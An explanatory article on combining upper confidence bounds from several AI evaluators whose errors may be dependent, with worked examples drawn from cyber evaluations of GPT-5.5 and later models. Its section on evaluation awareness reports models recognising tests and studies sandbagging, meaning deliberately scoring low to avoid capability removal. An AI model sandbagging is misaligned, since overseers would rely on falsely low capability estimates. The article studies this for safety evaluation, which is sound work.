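# Merging Capability Bounds from Several AI Evaluators When Their Dependence Is Unknown

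## Dangerous-capability rates, confidence bounds and third-party evaluators

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a protected computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and they increasingly invite outside organisations to run their own. The result is often a success rate with a margin of error, and different organisations may get different results for the same model.

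Suppose three organisations test one model on the same kind of task. With 95% confidence, the first puts the model's success rate at no more than 0.6%, the second at no more than 1% and the third at no more than 1.5%. None of them publishes the record of its attempts. The developer or a regulator wants a single upper bound. Taking the lowest looks like cherry-picking, taking the highest seems to discard two evaluations, and it is unclear what confidence level an average would have. The choice is hard because nobody knows how the three organisations' errors are related. If all three drew their tasks from the same small collection, one unlucky draw could mislead all of them, and three reassuring results would provide little more evidence than one.

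The number would typically go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a safety case whose main claim is that the model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A bound on the success rate would be one piece of evidence for that claim.

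### Who the evaluators are, and why they keep their data private

A third-party evaluator (hereafter "evaluator") is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model and reports a result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names several, including METR, which measures how long a task a model can finish on its own; SecureBio, which tests virology skills; and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming. Governments have evaluators too, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Evaluators' results are a check on the developer's own claims, but the AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, considers the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

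The aggregator, meaning whoever merges the evaluators' reports, usually has to work without the raw data, partly because the tasks are hazardous. A full record of a biological-weapons test would contain questions, and perhaps correct answers, that nobody should post online. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), advises developers to leave such details out of public reports and show them to an independent body, which then adds its own statement.

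Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on fresh ones. This problem is called contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists keeping questions or answers private as a way to reduce the risk. NIST, the US standards agency, keeps the test data for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme sequestered for the same reason. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions from the developer, so the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests.

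Contracts also restrict what evaluators can share. Those who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Its contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so by default evaluators can't share transcripts from pre-release tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that such terms reflect a worry that an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or carry know-how from one company to another. They think safeguards from other industries can probably address this. For now, an aggregator should expect to receive a percentage, perhaps an interval, and with luck the number of attempts.

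### From a test to an upper bound

Each evaluator tries to estimate the success rate, which is the probability that a given model, in a stated setup, completes a dangerous task drawn from a stated set of tasks. The setup includes the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget used to draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails every time with a bare prompt may do well with better tools. The success rate also depends on the set of tasks. If a model always solves one particular task out of a hundred and always fails the other 99, its success rate on a task picked at random from the hundred is 1%, but its rate on any single task is either 0 or 100%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists this kind of confusion, the mixing of different notions of performance, among the faults of benchmark reports.

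An evaluator can't observe the rate directly, so they infer it from the number of successes in a series of attempts. The running example from here on is a single evaluator who makes 300 independent attempts and sees no successes. (Attempts are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others.) If the true rate were 2%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.98, and 300 failures in a row would have probability 0.98^300, or about 0.002. This is a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test and every other assumption were true. For an upper bound, "at least as extreme" means no more successes than the evaluator saw.

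Before looking at the data, the evaluator fixes an error level, written α (alpha) and usually set at 0.05, and rejects any hypothetical rate whose p-value is no greater than α. The same test works for every other rate:

| Hypothetical success rate | p-value after 0 successes in 300 attempts | Verdict at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.741 | not rejected |
| 0.5% | 0.222 | not rejected |
| 0.9% | 0.066 | not rejected |
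| 1.0% | 0.049 | rejected |
| 2.0% | 0.002 | rejected |

The confidence interval consists of the rates that the test does not reject. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe a 95% interval as the range of values with a p-value above 0.05. In the example, the rates not rejected run from zero to a little under 1%. The top of that range is the upper bound, a one-sided confidence limit that the true rate exceeds with probability at most α.

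Greenland and colleagues warn that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind a test and does not show which of them is false. Three hundred failures would be surprising at a success rate of 2%, but they could be due to a broken tool that stopped the model from ever finishing a task. The p-value cannot distinguish this from real incapacity.

There is no need to test rates one by one to find the bound. If the true rate is r, the probability of n failures in n independent attempts is (1 − r)^n. This falls as r rises, so the bound is the value of r at which it equals α:

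(1 − r)^n = α, which gives r = 1 − α^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small medical trials, where a researcher might call a treatment harmless because none of a handful of patients had side effects. The formula is the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. With α = 0.05 and n = 300, the bound is 0.99%.

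The bound is easy to approximate by mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts.

The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when there are no successes. The observed rate and the estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width, as if 300 failures had proved the rate to be exactly zero. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations are approximately normal, and it also does badly in less extreme cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation of 80,000 small evaluations, with 3 to 100 data points each, in which intervals of this type broke down in many settings.

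The formula also gives the number of attempts an evaluator needs to reach a given bound. Lowering the 95% bound to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and 520 such attempts lower it to 0.57%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000. A smaller test with no successes is weak evidence against a rate that low, because 313 prompts have a 73% chance of producing no successes when the true rate is 0.1%. Thousands of long attempts are also hard to fit into a short evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

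### What the 95% refers to

The evaluator's result does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.99%, although this is a very common misreading. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and teachers of statistics, and found that people often misread confidence intervals as probability statements about the true value.

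The 95% is the coverage, the probability, over repetitions of the evaluation, that the reported interval contains the true rate. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator repeats the set of 300 attempts many times, 4.9% of the repetitions will have no successes. In those, the evaluator reports a bound of 0.99%, which is too low. In the rest, there is at least one success, the bound is 1.57% or more, and the interval contains the true rate. Coverage is therefore 95.1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, coverage is 100%, because the smallest bound that 300 attempts can produce is 0.99%. Coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

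Coverage is a property of the procedure used to compute a bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random and covers the truth in a fixed share of samples, from a confidence interval, which is one fixed output of that procedure. Once an evaluator has published a bound of 0.99%, the true rate is either below that figure or above it. A merged 95% bound is likewise valid only if the procedure that produces it would be wrong in at most 5% of repetitions of all the evaluations together.

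Reports also differ in whether they give a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. An equal-tailed two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, so its upper end is a 97.5% upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. With no harmful answers in n samples, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 1.22% for n = 300 and α = 0.05. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore publish 0.99% (one-sided) and 1.22% (two-sided), both labelled "95%", and an aggregator who missed the difference would wrongly conclude that their results disagree.

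### Independent attempts and independent evaluators

The zero-success formula needs independent attempts and exact counts, which published figures do not always supply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited developers' reports and found that an OpenAI figure referred to repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries each. Neither count can simply be used as n, the number of independent attempts. A reported 0% may also be a rounded figure. One success in 300 attempts is 0.33%, which rounds to 0%, but it raises the upper bound from 0.99% to 1.57%.

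Independence between evaluators is a separate matter, and it determines how their bounds can be merged. Suppose evaluators A and B each publish a 95% upper bound on the same rate, and each bound has exactly a 5% chance of being too low. Their errors are independent if B's bound still has a 5% chance of being too low when A's is too low. In that case, both bounds are too low with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and at least one is too low with probability 9.75%.

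Without the independence assumption, B might unknowingly repeat A's draw of tasks and get the same outcomes. Their bounds would then always be wrong together, so the chance that at least one is wrong would be 5%. At the other extreme, A and B might split a pool of tasks so that whenever A gets a misleadingly hard share, B gets an easy one. Their bounds would then never both be wrong, and at least one would be wrong 10% of the time. In all of these cases, both evaluators can report honestly and their published bounds can look the same.

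An aggregator who publishes the smaller of the two bounds is wrong whenever at least one of them is, so the true error level could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. One who publishes the larger is wrong only when both are, which could happen between 0% and 5% of the time. With three evaluators, the chance that all three bounds are too low could be as high as one in 20, the same as for a single report. Multiplying 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 gives one in 8,000, but this assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. A method that is valid under arbitrary dependence makes no assumption about how those errors are related, so it must hold its error level even in the least favourable case. Such methods include adding up error levels and averaging e-values (another measure of evidence).

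## What published third-party reports give an aggregator

Any method for merging bounds needs a valid input from each evaluator, usually a confidence interval, but evaluators often publish less than that. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in April, includes cybersecurity results from three outside evaluators who tested the model before its release. One reported success rates with margins of error, another reported rates without margins, and the third gave only a verbal judgement.

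### Three evaluations of GPT-5.5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of self-contained hacking tasks that require skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 66.7% ± 15.9% on a single attempt (pass@1) and solved 90.5% ± 12.9% of the tasks within five attempts (pass@5). GPT-5.4, the previous model, scored 52.4% ± 19.2% on pass@1 and 71.4% ± 19.8% on pass@5. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error.

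AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network where a complete 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It failed on another range that simulates an industrial control system, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts.

Irregular, a security company that tests models' offensive skills, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 challenges, with an average success rate of 26%, while GPT-5.4 solved 5 and averaged 9%. On Irregular's shorter "atomic" challenges, the averages were 98% for network attacks, 92% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 54% for evading detection. None of these figures has a margin of error.

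The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking puzzles and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. Its experts also probed the model by hand and saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. The card gives no numbers for these results.

| Evaluation | Number of tasks | Attempts per task | Result | Margin of error |
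|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert tasks | not given | not given | 66.7% on one attempt, 90.5% within five | ±15.9 and ±12.9 points |
| AISI, corporate network | 1 | 10 | 1 success | none |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 11 | not given | 26% average, 7 solved | none |
| CAISI | not given | not given | better than earlier GPT models | none |

An aggregator can only treat CAISI's finding as an interval from 0 to 100%, which rules nothing out. The corporate network is the easiest case because the card gives the number of successes and the number of attempts. If the ten attempts were independent, one success gives an exact 95% upper bound of 39.4% on the success rate.

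AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same 32-step range, which would make the upper bound 60.7%. The post does not explain why this differs from the earlier count. The institute may have run ten new attempts, perhaps with another setup, or the new count may include some of the old attempts. An aggregator who pooled the results as 4 successes in 20 might therefore count some attempts twice.

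### Recovering the counts behind a margin of error

OpenAI does not explain how AISI calculated its margins for the expert tasks, but it is possible to work backwards. The usual method treats each task as a draw from a larger population of similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of an average score as the square root of the scores' sample variance divided by the number of questions, n. The sample variance has n − 1 in its denominator. If every score is either 0 or 1 and the average is p, the 95% margin simplifies to

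margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)).

Solving for n gives n = 1 + p(1 − p) × (1.96/margin)². With p = 0.905 and a margin of 0.129, n is 20.8. Both published figures are rounded, and 21 is the only whole number consistent with that rounding. Nineteen successes out of 21 is 90.5%. GPT-5.4's 71.4% ± 19.8% also implies 21 tasks, of which the model solved 15.

So AISI's expert suite probably had 21 tasks. This is an inference, since the card gives neither the number of tasks nor the formula, but two separate results support it. The calculation also suggests that ± means a 95% interval, which the card doesn't specify, because assuming 90% or 99% gives numbers of tasks that cannot produce a score of 90.5%.

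With the counts in hand, an aggregator can compute the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval and compare it with the published one:

| Model, within five attempts | Inferred count | Published interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 of 21 | 77.6% to 103.4% | 69.6% to 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 21 | 51.6% to 91.2% | 47.8% to 88.7% |

The interval's upper end, 103.4%, is an impossible success rate, but this is harmless because anyone can cap it at 100%. The lower end matters more because it is eight points too high, which leaves out rates consistent with the data.

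For a rare capability, the same error would affect the upper end of the interval, which matters most for safety. Suppose a model had solved 2 of the 21 tasks instead of 19. The normal formula would put the upper end at 22.4%, but the exact interval would extend to 30.4%. A developer who needed to show that the rate was below 25% would therefore pass with the normal formula but fail with the exact interval.

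### How often normal intervals miss

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time on average, so its error rate was 7.5% rather than the stated 5%. Coverage was even lower in smaller tests.

These are averages over all possible rates, and the normal interval does far worse near 0 or 100%. On a test with 21 tasks and a true success rate of 5%, the model fails every task with probability 0.95^21, or 34%. The normal interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so the coverage of an interval labelled "95%" is at most 66%. Dangerous-capability bounds are most useful when the rate is low, so an aggregator should expect to deal with such cases. If the input intervals miss more often than their labelled rate,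 the merged interval can too.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, a different approximation that stays between 0 and 100%. They consider the exact interval too conservative, meaning wider than necessary. Their advice is reasonable for describing one benchmark result, but an aggregator who wants a guarantee has a reason to prefer the exact interval. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, while a method whose coverage averages 95% over many rates may fall short at the model's true rate.

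*Scoring Metrics*, a page of AISI's manual for its evaluation tool Inspect, now also recommends an interval that stays within 0 and 1 for scores such as accuracy. It cites small samples and proportions near the extremes as reasons.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

An exact interval still assumes that the data points are independent, and several attempts at one task usually are not. AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 show this. If every attempt had succeeded with probability 66.7%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five would have been 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6%, but the observed figure was 90.5%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 97.6%, against an observed 71.4%. This is probably because the models solve some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, so more attempts at a hard task add little.

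This affects the margin for the single-attempt rate. Suppose AISI made five attempts at each of the 21 tasks. Treating all 105 attempts as independent would give a margin of ±9.1 points, while a single attempt per task would give ±20.7. The published margin of ±15.9 is between the two, as one would expect if AISI averaged the attempts at each task and then treated the 21 averages as its data. If so, AISI handled the repetition sensibly, and the 105 attempts contained about as much information as 35 independent ones.

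An evaluator who ignored the repetition could publish a much lower bound than the evidence supports. The running example had 300 independent attempts without a success, for an upper bound of 0.99%. Suppose that another evaluator instead made ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and that the model either always solves a given task or always fails it. The last nine attempts at each task then add no information, so the effective number of attempts is 30 and the upper bound is 9.5%. Both evaluators could truthfully report "no successes in 300 attempts".

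The tasks themselves may also be related, for example because an evaluator made several from one template or one piece of software. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The experiment always used 100 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and changed only the number of templates:

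| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of a 95% interval that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, and a reader could not have told from the published result that the interval in the last row was wrong half the time.

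Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between the results of two problems from the same source. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7. A hundred such problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

These numbers are a poor guide to cyber tasks because they come from one small mathematics model, and variants of a template are unusually alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, coverage fell from 95% to 83% when all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark, and an aggregator who does not know how the tasks are grouped cannot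 correct for it.

The evaluator has more options than an aggregator. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage on the concentrated tests to 93–98%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself worked less well, giving 85% coverage with only ten templates. AISI uses a related method to estimate how long a task models can complete, resampling first tasks and then runs. Its longest estimates rest on six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to give much information about how much such tasks differ.

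Success within several attempts is harder to handle. Qiu's correction reached only 76% coverage for pass@16 on the ten-template test, and Bowyer and colleagues were unsure how best to build a conventional interval for such measures. But if the evaluator makes exactly k attempts at each task and records whether any succeeded, each task gives a single yes or no, and the exact interval applies as long as the tasks are independent. The inferred 19 of 21 fits this pattern.

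### Rates and counts without intervals

Irregular reports an average of 26% on CyScenarioBench without a margin of error, but the published figures limit how large or small the margin could be. The success rates on the 11 challenges must add up to about 2.86, and four of them are zero. If the other seven were all equal, the normal 95% margin would be ±12 points. If the model nearly always solved three of those seven and almost never solved the other four, the margin would be about ±26 points. An aggregator needs the rate for each challenge to tell which case is closer to the truth.

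Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound without those rates. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 11 gives t = 0.37, and adding that to the observed average of 26% gives an upper bound of 63%. The calculation needs no information about the number of attempts or the spread of the results, but it assumes that the 11 challenges are independent draws from the kind of task the aggregator cares about. The resulting bound is also far above the observed average.

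Larger counts give much narrower bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and hardware. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The exact 95% interval for 86 of 226 runs from about 32% to 45%, again if the challenges are independent. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. Zero successes in seven attempts give an upper bound of 35%, so this result is compatible with a model that can solve a third of such challenges.

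Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the FrontierCyber results down by difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. The company does not give the number of challenges at each level, so an aggregator cannot calculate a bound for the Hard ones directly. Nor can the aggregator reconstruct the numbers from the percentages and the totals, as with AISI's 21 tasks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges would reproduce all six percentages and both totals, but so would 35, 89 and 95.

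The biology results for Astra are even harder to use. SecureBio's scores on four question sets ranged from 57.7% to 65.9%, with no counts or intervals. The scores are also "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer, so even a reader who knew the size of a question set couldn't tell how many questions its score was based on.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. SecureBio's principles for model assessment state that it reports overall summary statistics so that developers cannot identify particular tasks and optimise for them. This also leaves an aggregator without the information needed to check or compute an interval.

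### What reporting standards ask for

Much of the missing information is already on the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the number of test items, representative performance statistics, a measure of uncertainty and the number of evaluation runs. They think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. Against this checklist, the GPT-5.5 card lacks the number of items for AISI's expert tasks and the uncertainty for CyScenarioBench, although it gives the uncertainty for the expert tasks and the number of items in CyScenarioBench.

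The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart), and to document how they combined several attempts at an item. Evaluators may choose the type of interval, so a normal-approximation interval for 21 tasks would comply. Most of the cyber evaluations described here test AI agents, and the guide puts such tests outside its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

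There is little evidence on how often reports comply with STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Reed and two co-authors, compares STREAM with the spring 2025 developer reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, and each had room for improvement. All three were weak on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions, among other areas. The authors chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports may well be worse. Reed also helped to write STREAM. The comparison covers developers' reports, not evaluators' own.

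STREAM's checklist does not include results for each task, so an aggregator could not check for clustering even if a report complied fully. An evaluator could publish these results without revealing any questions, as an unlabelled list of the attempts and successes on each task. For AISI's expert suite, the list would probably be 21 pairs of numbers. An aggregator could use it to compute an interval that allows for repeated attempts at the same task, and a note on which tasks share a source would help account for clustering between tasks. The main risk is that a developer who had logged the test could match the numbers to the tasks.

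## How separate evaluators' errors can be linked

Evaluators with different staff, funders and offices can still make the same mistake. For example, two organisations that have never been in contact can have dependent errors because they downloaded the same set of tasks.

The true success rate is fixed, so the randomness in an evaluation comes from which tasks are chosen, which outputs the model produces, and how those outputs are graded. Evaluators can share any of these, though some are much more likely to be shared than others.

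### Shared tasks and task authors

Suppose a second evaluator had tested GPT-5.5 on the same 21 expert tasks as AISI, with its own attempts. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, and each evaluator makes m attempts per task, the correlation between the two evaluators' scores is

mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If AISI made five attempts per task, its published margin implies a ρ of about 0.5, so the two scores would have a correlation of about 0.83. With normally distributed errors, two 95% upper bounds would then both be too low about 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent.

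Public benchmarks make this kind of overlap easy. US AISI (2024), the American institute that later became CAISI, used the public Cybench dataset in its cyber tests of OpenAI's o1. *CyberSecEval 4* packages another public set of cyber benchmarks for Inspect, the UK AISI's evaluation software, so two evaluators could end up with the same questions and scoring code.

Private tasks can have authors in common. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built its advanced hacking tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Irregular also evaluated GPT-5.5 itself, so two of the three outside cyber evaluations in OpenAI's system card share a task author. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* states that OpenAI and Anthropic use the company's tests too, so a developer's in-house result may not be independent of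 Irregular's. AISI's simulated networks came from another supplier, SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios to other customers.

Sharing an author probably links two evaluators' errors less strongly than sharing a task. An author may favour techniques that a given model handles badly, which would lower that model's scores on every suite the author worked on. The size of this effect is unclear, but in Qiu's programming data the source of a task explained only about 3% of the variation in results, and the effect of authorship could be just as small. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the company's own tasks as private and designed to avoid overlap with public challenges. That makes Irregular less likely to share tasks with an evaluator who uses Cybench, but its tasks could still resemble those it helped to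 write for AISI.

### Shared runs and shared graders

Evaluators are least likely to share the model's outputs, because each normally makes its own attempts, but the same runs sometimes appear in more than one publication. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested how models improve with larger computing budgets, and for cybersecurity it reused runs that AISI had collected earlier. An aggregator who treated this paper and AISI's original reports as separate evidence would count those runs twice. It can be hard to tell whether two reports overlap. For GPT-5.5's attempts at the 32-step network attack, The Decoder gives two successes in ten, which matches neither OpenAI's card nor AISI's later post.

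Evaluators often use another AI model to grade open-ended answers. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to grade both a medical benchmark and a general-knowledge one. If two evaluators use the same grader, they will make the same error whenever it misgrades a certain kind of answer. Grading causes little trouble in most hacking tests, where software checks whether the model has found a hidden string.

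Using different graders adds less independent evidence than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. The design effect applies to graders as it does to tasks from one source, with ρ as the average correlation between the graders' errors. Kohli found a ρ of 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

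Better graders may have even more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Weaker open models had less correlated errors. Neither experiment involved dangerous-capability tests, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the results are a good reason not to assume that graders from different companies err independently.

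### Shared software

Evaluators also need software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and lets it retry failed steps, and many of them use the same programs. METR, for instance, has moved its tests from its earlier framework to AISI's Inspect. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, and says it is giving evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models.

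OpenAI's reason is sensible, because users are likely to work with the model through Codex, and a test with cruder software could miss what they can do with it. Evaluators are free to go beyond this baseline, but if several of them use only the baseline, any weakness in Codex will affect all their results. An outage while two evaluators are testing would be a shared random error. A permanent weakness, such as a tool that the model cannot use properly, would lower every score in every repetition, which is a different problem from dependence.

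### Why shared bias is worse than dependence

If evaluators' errors are dependent but unbiased, each 95% interval still contains the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions, but the aggregator doesn't know how often the intervals miss together. If the evaluators share a bias, every interval is centred on the wrong value and can miss far more than 5% of the time.

Suppose a model's success rate is 2% with the tools and budget of a well-funded attacker, but only 0.5% in the cheaper setup that three evaluators all use. Their attempts are completely independent, and each publishes an exact 95% upper bound:

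| Attempts per evaluator | Chance that one evaluator's bound reaches 2% | Chance that all three bounds are below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 44% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 99% |

More attempts make the result worse, because the bounds converge on 0.5%. A cautious merging rule doesn't help either, because with 1,000 attempts per evaluator, even the highest of the three bounds is almost always too low.

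Methods for arbitrary dependence cannot fix this, because they assume each interval is valid. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) starts from K sets that each contain the target with probability at least 1 − α, and proves guarantees for the merged set from that condition. Here the three bounds meet the condition for the 0.5% rate but not for the 2% rate, which is the one a safety case needs if attackers can use the better setup.

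There is good evidence that evaluators have under-elicited models in the same way. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular in which recent models productively used token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically allowed (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a fixed budget can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so a limit that evaluators share may seriously bias their results even if it once had little effect.

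Performance on AISI's simulated networks had not levelled off even at 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI advises describing such results as lower-bound estimates of capability, but an aggregator needs an upper bound. A valid 95% upper limit on the success rate at 100 million tokens may still be below the success rate at a billion.

### Evaluation awareness

The model itself can also cause a shared bias. If it recognises a test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging), every evaluator may get a misleadingly low result. Using different task authors and software would not necessarily prevent this.

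Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) criticises such measurements for not showing whether the model recognised the test unprompted while working on the original task.

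Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately scoring badly, by creating situations in which high marks might lead the developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of the tests and 99.6% on a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. But on that third test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspicion that it was in an alignment evaluation in 52% of samples, compared with 0% when Apollo removed the incentive. In some samples, the reasoning named the type of test.

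GPT-5.5 often recognised the test and did well anyway, which is evidence against recognising a test automatically lowering scores. It is weaker evidence that the model never sandbags, since the model may have answered correctly because it saw that Apollo was looking for sandbagging. An ordinary biology or hacking test would not contain that clue.

The 2026 paper *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews other experiments, with mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while another team found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. A third group found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If this last result holds generally, awareness threatens capability bounds less than it threatens claims about a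 model's good behaviour.

An evaluator can decline to give a result if the model seems to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who did so for this reason in an alignment assessment. Someone merging capability bounds could enter such a refusal only as an interval from 0 to 100%, which would leave out the warning that the model may have recognised the test.

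### The duplicate-data argument

Even when no evaluator is biased, a simple argument limits what an aggregator can gain from several reports that agree. Take three evaluators who each report no successes in 300 attempts and an upper bound of 0.99%. It is tempting to think that three such results must justify something lower. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. The merging rule must give a valid 95% bound however the evaluators' errors are related.
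2. The errors could be related because all K reports come from the same runs.
3. In that case, the K reports contain only one evaluator's information.
4. The rule takes only the reports as input, so it must treat K copies in the same way as K separate evaluations that happen to agree.
5. Therefore K matching reports cannot support a tighter bound than one report.

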